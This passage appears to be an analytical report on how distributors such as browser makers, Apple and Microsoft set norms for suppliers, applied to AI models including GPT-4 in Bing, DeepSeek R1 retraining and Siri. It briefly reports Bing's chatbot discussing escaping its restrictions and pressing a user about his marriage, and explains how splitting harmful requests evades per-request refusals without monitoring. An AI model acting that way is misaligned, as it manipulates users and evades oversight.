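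Entrust, a smaller issuer by then, got less time. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from November, because of six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. In January 2025 Entrust (2025) announced that it was selling its public certificate business to Sectigo, which it described as a change of focus. Entrust had voted against the browser makers in 2019 and 2020, but the reasons Google gave concern Entrust's incident record, and there is no public evidence of retaliation.

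Google makes a browser and also runs its own issuer, Google Trust Services, so it sets rules for its competitors. It may still act fairly, but it is an exception to Grindal and colleagues' argument that browser makers have no reason to exclude issuers unfairly because the two do not compete.

Two limits on the veto come from outside the certificate market. Apple's policies prevent Chrome on the iPhone from using Google's list, so the owner of the operating system overrules the browser maker there. The EU has also revised its electronic identity law to make browsers recognise and display certain certificates, so a legislature can evidently take away part of the veto. Dikshit et al. (2025) report in *EU Policies Meet Global Practices* that browser makers and security researchers warned of harm to trust on the web, while others dismissed their arguments as disinformation.

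### Carriers lose control of the phone

Before 2007, mobile carriers, the firms that run the networks, were the main distributors of phone software in the United States. They sold most handsets, usually at a subsidised price, and told manufacturers which features they wanted. Customers bought games and ringtones largely from a carrier-controlled menu on the phone. A games company needed the carrier's approval to appear on that menu and gave the carrier a share of its revenue.

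The law professor Tim Wu argued in *Wireless Carterfone* (2007) that carriers used this position to make manufacturers leave out or cripple useful features, including Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and easy transfer of photos. Verizon's version of the Motorola V710, for instance, could not send files over Bluetooth, and customers sued. Carriers said they had to protect their networks, but they also sold picture messages, which people would need less if they could transfer photos for free.

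Apple had never sold a phone of its own before it entered this market. Verizon rejected Apple's terms, but AT&T's mobile business, then called Cingular, agreed to let Apple control the iPhone's design and software in return for the exclusive right to sell it in the United States. The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and a year later Apple opened its App Store with about 500 apps, all of which it had approved. Google opened a store for Android phones in October 2008 with looser rules for admitting apps.

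Smartphones still needed the carriers' networks, but customers now chose the phone first and the carrier second. People who wanted an iPhone would change carrier to get one, which gave Apple a much better outside option than an ordinary handset maker had. The carriers had owned the scarce complementary asset, in Teece's sense, but within a few years the phone's operating system and app store had become scarcer.

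Carriers lost control over smartphone apps gradually. In 2009 the US telecoms regulator asked why Google's calling app, Google Voice, was missing from the App Store. Apple replied that it had made that decision without consulting AT&T, but disclosed that its contract barred it from enabling internet calls over AT&T's mobile network without AT&T's permission. AT&T gave that permission in October 2009. Until then, Apple decided which apps appeared in the store, but AT&T could stop them from making internet calls over its network. On Android, carriers kept more power for longer. When Google's Galaxy Nexus phone reached Verizon in 2011 without the Google Wallet payment app, Google said that Verizon had asked for its removal. Verizon was then building a rival payment service with other carriers.

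### App Tracking Transparency

By 2021 Apple controlled the iPhone's software closely enough to restrict an advertising business that many of its largest suppliers depended on. Advertisers had long used a number on each iPhone, the Identifier for Advertisers, to recognise the same device in different apps. A shoe seller could use it to learn that someone who saw its advertisement on Facebook later bought the shoes in another app.

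Apple's App Tracking Transparency rule took effect with iOS 14.5 in April 2021. An app must now show a standard system message asking for permission before it tracks the user across other companies' apps and websites. If the user refuses, the operating system gives the app a string of zeros in place of the phone's advertising identifier. Apple also forbids apps to track the user by other means, such as a "fingerprint" built from the phone's settings and characteristics, or to withhold features from people who refuse. The rule covers combining data from different companies, so a company may still use what it learns within its own apps.

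Most people refused, although estimates vary widely. In the first weeks, the analytics firm Flurry reported that about 12% of users worldwide and 4% in the United States allowed tracking. AppsFlyer, an advertising measurement firm, reported about 40% among users of apps that showed the message. The firms studied different sets of apps and counted users differently, so neither figure is reliable for iPhone users in general. Even at the higher rate, advertisers lost the identifier for most of the people asked.

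Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had fought the rule with full-page newspaper advertisements presenting it as an attack on small businesses, but it complied. In February 2022 its finance chief, David Wehner, estimated that Apple's changes would cost Meta about $10 billion in revenue that year, against revenue of roughly $118 billion in 2021. Wehner was explaining a weak forecast to investors, and Meta was also losing attention to TikTok, so the figure is best read as a rough indication of the damage. Despite its wealth and vast audience, Meta had no phone operating system of its own to move users to.

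It is less clear how much tracking stopped than how many people refused it. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig et al., 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after the change. Apple's system blocked the identifier as promised, but many apps kept collecting device information that could be used for fingerprinting. The study also found a few apps using a company's servers to compute a shared identifier for the same device, which broke Apple's rules. Because Apple controlled its own identifier, a user's refusal to share it took effect immediately, but Apple could not see what another firm's server did with data the app had legitimately received.

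The rule also suited Apple. Its advertising business sells places in App Store search results, and it can measure how well those ads work without tracking people in other companies' apps. The analytics firm Branch estimated in 2021 that Apple's share of iPhone app installations from ad clicks had risen from 17% to 58% in a year. Part of that increase may reflect the difficulty of crediting installations to Apple's rivals under the rule, but that difficulty also helps Apple.

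European competition regulators have objected to how Apple applied its tracking rule, while accepting that protecting privacy is a legitimate aim. In March 2025 France's regulator fined Apple €150 million after finding that Apple's message did not satisfy European privacy law by itself, so other firms had to ask for consent a second time, whereas Apple had made the process easier for its own services. Italy's regulator reached a similar conclusion that December and fined Apple about €98 million, which Apple said it would appeal. At the end of 2025 the rule was still in force, but Germany's regulator was consulting on Apple's offer to use more neutral wording, including in Apple's own requests, and Poland's had recently opened an investigation.

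### What an AI model changes

In both cases a distributor imposed a rule that important suppliers opposed, and the suppliers complied because they had no comparable way to reach the same people. Apple's self-interest was much clearer in the tracking case than in the certificate case. That matters when judging the rules, but it didn't affect who set them. Years later, regulators used competition law to penalise Apple for the self-serving parts of the tracking rule, while users kept the privacy protection.

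The carriers' experience weakens the thesis more. They too had imposed restrictions that suppliers disliked, but they lost that power to Apple because customers wanted the iPhone enough to change networks for it. Control of a channel can therefore explain who sets norms in a given year without being a lasting advantage. A model developer whose assistant people seek out could in principle repeat what Apple did to the carriers. This would be much harder for a developer whose model runs unseen inside another company's product.

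Rules are also harder to enforce on AI models than on certificates and apps. A browser can read a certificate's expiry date and reject an expired one on its own. A phone maker can't check a model's behavior that way, because the model may answer a million harmless questions well and still fail on the next one. The tracking studies suggest that a phone maker will probably control an assistant's access to messages or location about as firmly as Apple controlled the advertising identifier, but will have much less control over what happens on the developer's servers.

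AI developers are also harder to replace than certificate issuers. Fifty-five issuers had votes in the Forum in 2023, and their certificates do nearly the same job. The strongest models have far fewer suppliers, and customers find it hard to leave the one they know. The closest parallel is Symantec, whose certificates Chrome continued to accept for more than a year after Google had lost confidence in the company. A developer also keeps control over a hosted model after the sale, which issuers mostly lacked over their certificates.

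One distributor's rule for AI may not spread as Apple's 398-day limit did. A website presents the same certificate to everyone, whereas a developer can supply one model to many customers, each with its own instructions and filters. A phone maker might therefore get a strict assistant for its own users without changing other deployments. A rule that the developer has to train into the model could still spread, because separate versions cost money and the developer may prefer to give all its customers the strict one.

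Browser makers wanted shorter certificate lifetimes and Apple wanted less tracking, so each could enforce its stricter rule by rejecting whatever did not comply. A distributor that wants a hosted model to follow a looser rule cannot get it by rejection. Neither case involved a distributor that wanted a supplier to do something the supplier considered unsafe.

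## Microsoft as distributor of OpenAI and DeepSeek models

Microsoft owns several channels through which people reach AI models, including the Bing search engine; the Azure cloud service, where businesses rent models for their own products; and Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel and other Office programs. It distributes both closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and open-weight models, such as R1, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in January 2025. Unlike the distributors in the browser and phone cases, Microsoft went ahead in 2022 and 2023 with a use of its supplier's product that the supplier, OpenAI, reportedly thought premature.

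### A joint safety board and a test in India

Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and gained the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products. The two firms also agreed to review powerful models through a joint Deployment Safety Board. In a 2023 response to the British government, Microsoft said the firms had jointly defined capability thresholds. A model that reached a threshold needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. The firms set up the process in 2021, before any law required it, and used it for several models, including GPT-4. If it worked as described, each firm had a say in the other's launches.

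In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without completing that review. Most of what the public knows about this comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, and Microsoft went ahead without the board's clearance.

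Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* found evidence that a public test of the chatbot was running in India in November 2022, with much the same faults that later made it notorious. Microsoft's account of its testing has changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". It later denied that the 2022 test involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

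OpenAI's board of directors, which is separate from the joint safety board, learned of the test by chance. According to a New Yorker passage quoted in *OpenAI #16* by the blogger thezvi, an employee asked one director, Tasha McCauley, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefing. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that "it just was kind of completely ignored". TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the warning signs that led the directors to briefly fire Altman in 2023.

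Only one investigation supports the claim that OpenAI advised against the test, but there is now little doubt that Microsoft skipped the review. There is no public sign that OpenAI punished Microsoft for this, for example by withholding the next version of the model. By the standard of the earlier bargaining example, the joint review was a negotiable rule, because OpenAI continued the partnership after Microsoft broke the rule.

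### The Bing release of February 2023

Microsoft opened its new Bing to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. Its chatbot ran on a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had not yet released. Within days it was arguing with users and discussing ways to escape its restrictions. Fortune (2023) describes an exchange in which the chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and insisted that he was not happily married. It called itself Sydney, which was Microsoft's internal code name for it.

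That June, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch and suggested that it move more slowly, because the model needed more training to reduce inaccurate and bizarre answers. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* and other outlets relayed the story, which relied on unnamed sources. In a Wired interview quoted by HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella said that Microsoft had waited in order to build a "safety harness", and suggested that some faults would only show up with real users. Both accounts can be true, since Microsoft evidently did some safety work and OpenAI may still have thought it was not enough.

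Microsoft also imposed the remedy. On 17 February it limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day (a turn is one question and its reply), explaining that very long conversations could confuse the model. It raised the limits to six and 60 a few days later, and Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* notes that it had expanded them by June. The limit was crude because it also cut off harmless conversations, but Microsoft could apply it almost at once in its own software, while the training OpenAI had recommended would have taken much longer.

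This is the first case so far in which a distributor got a looser rule than its supplier reportedly wanted. It supports the thesis that channel owners set the norms, with two reservations. First, OpenAI gave advice and then supplied the model anyway, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Second, the dispute was about when to launch. Neither firm wanted a chatbot that told users to leave their spouses, and Microsoft tightened its rules as soon as this behaviour became public.

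In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT after giving Microsoft only a few weeks' notice, although some Microsoft executives had misgivings about the timing. OpenAI was much smaller than Microsoft and depended on its money and computers. Each firm decided when to launch in the channel it owned, despite the other's doubts, so size alone does not explain the outcome either.

### What each side holds now

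The two firms have since rewritten their agreement twice. The table compares the terms OpenAI (2025) announced in October with the revision OpenAI (2026) announced in April. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI had defined as a system that can do most economically valuable mental work at least as well as a person.

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
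| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI; exclusive until AGI | Through 2032; not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI may sell | Access for software developers only on Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers; other products on any cloud | All products on any cloud, normally on Azure first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | A share of revenue until a panel of experts verifies AGI | The same share through 2030, up to a total cap |
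| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | No change announced | No more revenue share |

Before October 2025, OpenAI alone could declare that it had reached AGI. As Fortune explains, people saw this as a possible way for OpenAI to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would make the declaration too early. An independent panel must now verify any such claim, and Microsoft's licence continues regardless, so OpenAI lost its best threat. In April 2026, however, it gained the freedom to sell all its products through Microsoft's competitors. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds. The revision removed any doubt about what it could offer there.

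The licence matters more for safety norms than the money does. Under the 2025 terms, Microsoft has rights to the parameters of OpenAI's models, which are closed to the public, and to the code for running and fine-tuning them. In Teece's example, the maker of a chemical catalyst can stop supplying a customer that breaks the rules. OpenAI has largely given up that power over Microsoft until 2032.

The announced terms contain very little about safety. Microsoft's rights to models after AGI come with "appropriate safety guardrails", which the announcement does not define, and neither announcement mentions the Deployment Safety Board. One 2025 clause does affect a safety decision, because it allows OpenAI to release open-weight models that meet certain capability criteria. This implies that OpenAI had previously needed Microsoft's agreement to release a model's weights. The other public terms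 divide money and access, as expected from the bargaining example, but the full contracts are secret and may well contain more.

### Whose safeguards run on Azure

A business can buy access to the same OpenAI model from OpenAI or from Microsoft, but the safeguards differ. Microsoft runs the model on its own Azure servers, and its 2025 documentation stated that customers' prompts and the model's answers were not available to OpenAI. The model keeps the behaviour that OpenAI trained into it, including the root rules on self-harm and weapons. OpenAI's guardrails and monitoring do not carry over, so Microsoft supplies its own, along with a code of conduct for customers.

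Microsoft's default filter checks both the prompt and the answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. It rates the severity of what it finds and blocks anything rated medium or high. Customers can make the filter stricter, or loosen it so that it blocks only high-severity text. They need Microsoft's approval to turn it off or to have it label text without blocking it. A crisis line whose callers describe self-harm would have an obvious reason to apply.

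Microsoft looks for repeated signs of misuse across many requests, and may store suspicious prompts and answers for its staff to examine. Customers with confidential material, such as hospitals and law firms, can apply to Microsoft, rather than OpenAI, to have the storage and human review stopped.

A customer with both exemptions would be left with OpenAI's trained refusals and few other safeguards. Those refusals should be enough for most requests about self-harm, where a root rule applies. They protect less well against misuse of dangerous capabilities, because someone planning a cyberattack can split the work into harmless-looking requests that only monitoring would connect. On Azure, that monitoring depends on Microsoft as the distributor.

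### Anthropic's models in Copilot

Copilot relied on OpenAI for its first two years. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises The Information's reporting on how that changed. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Charles Lamanna, a senior executive, proposed paying Anthropic for its models. Microsoft's commercial chief objected to the price because the company could already use OpenAI's models at no extra cost. Lamanna persuaded Nadella with demonstrations in which Anthropic's models were better at the mathematics in Excel and made better-looking slides.

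Lamanna also wanted to end what he called "model monogamy", because a product built around one model comes to depend on that model's behaviour. Xu and colleagues describe the same kind of dependence in customers who learn to use one developer's model. Copilot can now choose the cheapest model that will do each task well, and most Office users let it choose.

Microsoft has also been developing its own models. Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, reported in July that Microsoft was using them for some features in place of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. One is a reasoning model, which Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* describes as trained to follow several layers of instructions and suited to business use.

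Microsoft clearly has a better alternative to OpenAI than it did in 2023, when it had no comparable replacement for GPT-4, but using it is expensive. Parekh reports that Microsoft is on course to pay Anthropic more than $2 billion a year, and that it moved some work back to OpenAI once OpenAI's models had caught up. As long as OpenAI's models cost Microsoft nothing extra, every task it moves to Anthropic adds to its bill.

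Better alternatives to OpenAI have not clearly given Microsoft looser safety rules. Lamanna argued for the change by citing quality and dependence, and there is no public report of Microsoft threatening to leave OpenAI over a safety rule. Anthropic may even be harder to overrule than OpenAI, because Claude ran outside Microsoft's own systems when Microsoft added it to Copilot in September 2025. Microsoft therefore had less control over Claude than it has over OpenAI's models on Azure.

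Copilot's automatic choice of model lets Microsoft change which developer's norms apply to a task without editing the models. OpenAI and Anthropic train their models under different rules, so two Copilot users with similar requests may get different refusals depending on which model the software chooses.

### How Microsoft and Perplexity retrained R1

DeepSeek published R1's parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone alter and sell the model, and so deliberately gave up what complementary-asset theory calls appropriability. R1 refused many questions on subjects politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, or answered them with the government's position. DeepSeek probably had little choice, since Chinese rules for generative AI require providers to uphold "core socialist values". But R1 was comparatively willing to help with harmful requests.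 On *DeepSeek R1 0528*, its Azure page for a later version, Microsoft warns that it and outside researchers found R1 "less aligned than other models".

In February 2025, Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, released its own version of DeepSeek's R1, named *R1 1776* after the year of American independence. According to Perplexity's announcement, human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors, and the company used them to build a classifier that recognised questions on those topics in several languages. It then searched its users' queries, with their permission, for ones that triggered the classifier. This produced about 40,000 prompts, for which Perplexity collected factual answers with reasoning, and it trained R1 on the results. It tested the new model on more than 1,000 questions, with people and language models judging whether the answers were evasive.

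Microsoft wanted its version of R1 that April to answer questions on the blocked topics and produce less harmful output. The model card, *MAI-DS-R1*, lists two sets of training examples. About 110,000 concerned safety and came from Tulu 3, a public collection for post-training. Another 350,000 or so, in many languages, covered topics on which people had reported bias. Microsoft used R1 to write the reasoning and final answers for both sets, then trained the model on them. R1 evidently had much of the knowledge already, and the new training changed whether it used that knowledge in its answers.

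Microsoft tested all three models on blocked topics, using 3,300 prompts in 11 languages, and on harmful output, using 320 requests from HarmBench. HarmBench is a public test that covers subjects such as chemical weapons, cybercrime and copyright. A lower score means the model complied with fewer harmful requests.

| Measure | Original R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts on blocked topics answered | 30.7% | 99.1% | 99.3% |
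| How well the answers met the question, from 0 to 4 | 1.68 | 2.76 | 3.62 |
| Harmful requests fulfilled in the final answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| Harmful content in the written reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |
| Chemical and biological requests fulfilled | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
| Cybercrime requests fulfilled | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |

Microsoft and Perplexity both removed nearly all of DeepSeek R1's political refusals. Only Microsoft, which had also trained its version for safety, made the model's final answers much safer. Perplexity's version, R1 1776, gave slightly less safe final answers than the original, but the difference was 13 requests out of 320 and could be due to chance.

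The fall in harmful answers from 44.1% to 20.9% overstates the improvement on the most serious risks. Microsoft's figures imply that 80 of the 320 requests concerned copyright and account for just over half of the reduction. Without them, the rate fell from about 34% to 19%. Microsoft's model still complied with more than a third of the cybercrime requests. Microsoft was also grading its own model against a competitor's, partly on a test it had written, although HarmBench is independent.

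Microsoft's retraining did little damage to the model's other abilities. Microsoft's version scored the same as the original on American competition mathematics problems and slightly higher on a broad test of knowledge. Perplexity's version, R1 1776, scored 79.6% on mathematics questions in Chinese, down from the original's 88.0%, although Perplexity had said that reasoning was unaffected.

DeepSeek had no part in any of this. It had consented in advance, through R1's licence, to whatever others might do with the model, so it could neither approve nor prevent a particular change. Microsoft sold the model while rejecting DeepSeek's own channel, its app. In May 2025 Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told a US Senate hearing that the company did not let employees use the app, because of concerns about data and propaganda.

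It is less clear how many people the new norm reached. Azure customers could also choose DeepSeek's R1 0528, which Microsoft had not modified and which came with a recommendation to add Azure's filters. The *MAI DS R1* listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that connects customers with firms hosting models, shows that no provider there had served Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025. Microsoft showed that a distributor can change a developer's norms, but most R1 users probably never used Microsoft's version.

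### Comparing Microsoft's control over the two models

When Microsoft and OpenAI differed over timing, Microsoft's decision held. In their known disagreement over content, Microsoft was the stricter company, so the case does not help to decide between the thesis and the rival view. In October 2025, soon after OpenAI announced plans to allow erotica for verified adults, the head of Microsoft AI, Mustafa Suleyman, said that Microsoft would not offer it. Microsoft's rules also prevailed over DeepSeek's in MAI-DS-R1, where they were looser on politics and stricter on harm. DeepSeek's rules continued to apply in its own app.

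Microsoft can change Azure's filters and monitoring, and Copilot's instructions, without asking OpenAI or DeepSeek. It can also retrain DeepSeek's R1. It is uncertain whether Microsoft may retrain OpenAI's models to remove a refusal. It has their parameters and code, so the obstacle would be the contract or the damage to its partnership with OpenAI, of which it owns about 27%. An ordinary Azure customer has neither the parameters of OpenAI's models nor rights to them, and has to accept OpenAI's root rules.

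If the partnership ended, Microsoft would lose access to strong models it can use at no extra charge, and would have to rely on Anthropic's models and its own. OpenAI would lose a large sales channel, but it can sell through other clouds and has its own users in ChatGPT. OpenAI could not revoke the licence by leaving the partnership. DeepSeek had even less bargaining power, because Microsoft needed nothing more from it once R1's parameters were public. DeepSeek could refuse to publish its next model, but that would not affect existing copies of R1.

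Microsoft publicly changed the norms trained into DeepSeek's open-weight R1, but there is no public evidence that it did the same to OpenAI's models. This fits the prediction that distributors have the most control over a model's norms when the model is easy to copy. It is a weak test, though, because Microsoft had a reason to change R1's political refusals and no known wish to remove a comparable rule from GPT. Microsoft's licence also gives it more access to OpenAI's models than other distributors have, so a developer that keeps its parameters to itself should be harder to overrule than OpenAI was in 2023.

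Open weights also limit the distributor's control. Microsoft released MAI-DS-R1 under the MIT licence too, so another firm can download it, train the political refusals back in or remove the added safety training, and offer the result through its own channel.

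## Apple's use of ChatGPT and Gemini on the iPhone

Apple uses two outside developers' models on the iPhone in very different ways. Since December 2024, Siri has been able to pass a question to ChatGPT, which answers under its own name. In September 2026, Apple released iOS 27 (AppleInsider, *iOS 27 is available to download to your iPhone right now*, 2026). Its new Siri runs on models that Apple built with Google and presents as its own. Microsoft could retrain DeepSeek's R1 because the licence allowed anyone to do so, but Apple had to negotiate for its control. It has far more control over the models it built with Google than over ChatGPT.

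### ChatGPT as a named service

The ChatGPT extension is off until the user turns it on. Once it is on, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*, a request that names ChatGPT, such as "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", goes straight to OpenAI. For other requests, Apple's software checks whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer and asks the user before sending anything. Users can turn this confirmation off.

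The data rules depend on whether the user signs in to ChatGPT. If the user isn't signed in, OpenAI receives the request, any attachments and details such as the time zone, country, device type and language. Apple hides the user's IP address and supplies only an approximate location. OpenAI must not store the request or answer unless the law requires it, and must not train its models on them. OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple’s integrations* contains the same commitments. If the user signs in, OpenAI's own privacy policy and the user's ChatGPT settings apply, so OpenAI may keep the conversation and train on it.

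In both cases, OpenAI decides what ChatGPT may say. Apple's terms for the extension contain no rules about this, and OpenAI refers users to its ordinary usage policies. OpenAI also runs the model on its own servers, so it can apply guardrails in addition to the behaviour it trained into the model.

Apple got a stricter data rule than OpenAI normally applies to its own users, but did not change the content rules. This is weak evidence for the view that channel owners set the norms, because a distributor being stricter is also consistent with the rival view.

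However, the data rule makes some safety measures harder to apply. Suppose the 15-year-old from the earlier example asks ChatGPT about self-harm through Siri, without an account. Apple does not list her age among the details that go to OpenAI, and OpenAI has no history from which to estimate it and no linked parent to notify. The root rule against encouraging self-harm still applies, but the extra protections for teenagers probably don't, unless she mentions her age. OpenAI also can't look for patterns of misuse across requests it hasn't stored.

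OpenAI may not learn that ChatGPT gave a bad answer. Users report problems through Apple, and Apple's *Report a Concern & Privacy* explains that Apple sends a report about ChatGPT to OpenAI only if the user separately agrees. Apple first removes the user's name and e-mail address, and OpenAI may use the report only to understand and fix that problem and related ones.

### Low use and two lawsuits

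Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Apple was not paying OpenAI for ChatGPT, because Apple considered access to its users worth at least as much as money. OpenAI seems to have been disappointed with what it got. Its complaints became public through a lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. *Musk withdraws lawsuit against Apple over OpenAI deal* (Kitson, 2026) reports that xAI accused Apple of giving ChatGPT an unfair advantage over competing AI services under the 2024 agreement.

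In a court filing that became public in September 2026, OpenAI described ChatGPT in Siri as "dramatically underperforming". TechRadar's *‘Apple Intelligence saw minimal usage’* quotes the same filing, in which OpenAI blamed low use of Apple's AI features in general. OpenAI had a reason to play down the deal, since it was defending itself against the charge that the deal had helped it too much. But it had been unhappy for some time. AppleInsider's *ChatGPT as an extension in Siri dramatically underperformed, says OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI had earlier considered suing Apple over the partnership.

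OpenAI's content rules apply only to requests that reach OpenAI, so low use of the extension limits their effect. Apple left the extension off by default and made Siri usually ask before using it. These choices protect privacy and reduce the number of conversations that OpenAI's rules govern. Microsoft has a similar power when its software chooses a model for each Copilot task. However, iPhone owners can still open the ChatGPT app, so Apple's decisions about Siri did not cut OpenAI off from them.

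xAI dropped its claims against Apple in September 2026 and kept those against OpenAI, as Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*, reported. OpenAI asked to see the settlement, but the judge refused, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026). The settlement leaves open whether Apple's preference for ChatGPT was lawful, and outsiders can't tell whether Apple promised xAI anything, such as a place for its chatbot in Siri.

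Apple had sued OpenAI in July for allegedly using stolen confidential information to "jumpstart its hardware efforts" (Zimmermann, 2026, *Apple sues OpenAI over 'pervasive' theft of trade secrets*). Ulanoff (2026), in *Apple vs OpenAI lawsuit*, thought the accusations, if true, could end the partnership.

Apple and OpenAI have not ended the ChatGPT integration so far. OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence* still describes the extension as available, and *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026) shows how to change between the two in iOS 27, where Siri is the default. The companies' dispute is about devices rather than safety, but it affects how well each could do without the other. If OpenAI succeeds in selling its own device, it will need Apple less.

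### Gemini as an ingredient

Apple and Google announced in a joint statement on 12 January 2026 that the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" under a multi-year collaboration (Google, 2026). Apple had concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for the technology.

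Commentators disagree about how Apple's models relate to Gemini. Some coverage treats them as independent of Gemini. Readers could take Craig Federighi's remark that the product contains "none" of Google's assistant to mean the same, but he was talking about the Gemini chatbot, not the family of models that shares its name. Willison calls the models on Apple's servers "Gemini models". In its technical description, Apple calls the models "custom-built in collaboration with Google" and never mentions Gemini. The joint statement is the best guide because both firms agreed on its wording. The phrase "based on" rules out independence from Gemini but leaves open how closely Apple's models are related to it.

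Apple describes five models, which share a common starting point and then specialise.

| Model | Main use | Where it runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AFM 3 Core | Everyday language tasks; 3 billion parameters | On the device |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Speech, dictation and images; 20 billion parameters, of which 1 to 4 billion are active at a time | On Apple's more capable devices |
| AFM 3 Cloud | General requests too large for the device | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips |
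| ADM 3 Cloud | Creating and editing images | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Complex reasoning and using tools to carry out tasks | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud |

Private Cloud Compute is Apple's system for handling requests on servers without storing users' data or sharing it with anyone, including Apple. Apple says the same guarantees apply to the part of the system that runs in Google's data centres. If so, Google can't read what people ask Siri, even when those data centres process the requests.

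Apple writes that it scaled up pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, on "cloud TPU accelerators". TPUs are Google's AI chips. For post-training, Apple then used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, and several rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewards better answers. Apple describes all of this as its own work and does not separate out Google's contribution.

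The Information reported in January 2026 that Apple could fine-tune Google's model itself and ask Google to change aspects of how it works. Apple's description of its post-training supports the claim about fine-tuning. The claim that Apple can request changes is unconfirmed, and neither the joint statement nor Apple's description mentions such a right.

### Apple's safety process

Apple uses red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad answers, in addition to the safety taxonomy, post-training and guardrail models mentioned earlier. Native speakers refine the tests. Apple does not attribute any of these steps to Google.

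Almost all of the published results are about quality. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud to Apple's 2025 server model on 64.7% of text prompts and preferred the older model on 8.7%, with the rest presumably ties. Overall satisfaction was about 10% higher for AFM 3 Cloud Pro than for AFM 3 Cloud. Apple reports only "significant progress" on safety and gives no figures, but it promised a technical report with more evaluations later that summer.

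Microsoft's model card for its version of R1 was more informative, because it included the share of harmful requests that the model fulfilled. Apple's description doesn't show whether the new Siri refuses more than Google's own Gemini does, or how often it fails to respond well to someone in distress. Apple's process is evidence that the company has the relevant controls, but not that it uses them well.

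Apple also sets the terms for users. In its usage terms for Apple Intelligence, its name for its AI features, Apple reserves the right to restrict "abusive, automated, fraudulent, illegal or otherwise unreasonable use", set age limits that vary by region, and change or remove features without notice. The terms do not mention Google or its policies.

Enforcing those terms may be hard. Apple lists usage volume, frequency and patterns among the signs of unreasonable use, and it could observe some of these without reading anyone's requests. It can also filter each request as the server handles it. But if Private Cloud Compute works as described, neither Apple nor Google can go back over a user's conversations to connect a series of harmless-looking questions, the way Microsoft's monitoring on Azure is meant to. Apple's privacy promise removes a safeguard that a developer hosting its own model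 would normally have.

The table compares the two arrangements.

| | ChatGPT extension | New Siri |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the user sees | ChatGPT | Siri |
| Who runs the model | OpenAI | Apple, partly on computers in Google's cloud |
| Who does the final training | OpenAI | Apple |
| Content rules | OpenAI's usage policies | Apple's taxonomy and usage terms |
| Data rules | Apple's limits without an account; OpenAI's policy with one | Apple's |

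The same girl could therefore get answers under two sets of rules on one phone. Apple's training and filters shape the reply if she asks Siri about self-harm, but OpenAI's shape it if she asks Siri to pass the question to ChatGPT.

Price may be part of the explanation. If Bloomberg's reports are right, Apple paid OpenAI nothing and left OpenAI in charge of content, but agreed to pay Google a large sum for technology that Apple could reshape. The $1 billion would buy much more than the right to set norms, so the comparison is rough. Still, it fits Grossman and Hart's idea that the owner of an asset decides whatever the contract leaves open, since OpenAI is the first to deal with unforeseen problems in ChatGPT and Apple is the first to deal with those in Siri.

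### Rules for apps that use Apple's models

Apple also supplies its models to other firms. App makers can use a toolkit called the Foundation Models framework to build features on the model already on the user's device. Apple's position towards these app makers is much the same as OpenAI's towards its business customers, and Apple's terms are strict.

Anyone who uses Apple's Foundation Models framework must follow the company's acceptable-use requirements. Law Insider's *Foundation Models Framework Clause Samples* reproduces a contract clause that also obliges app makers to "maintain reasonable guardrails" of their own in support of those requirements. According to WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, Apple recommended in a 2025 training session that developers layer its built-in guardrails, the app's instructions to the model and controls on what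 users can enter.

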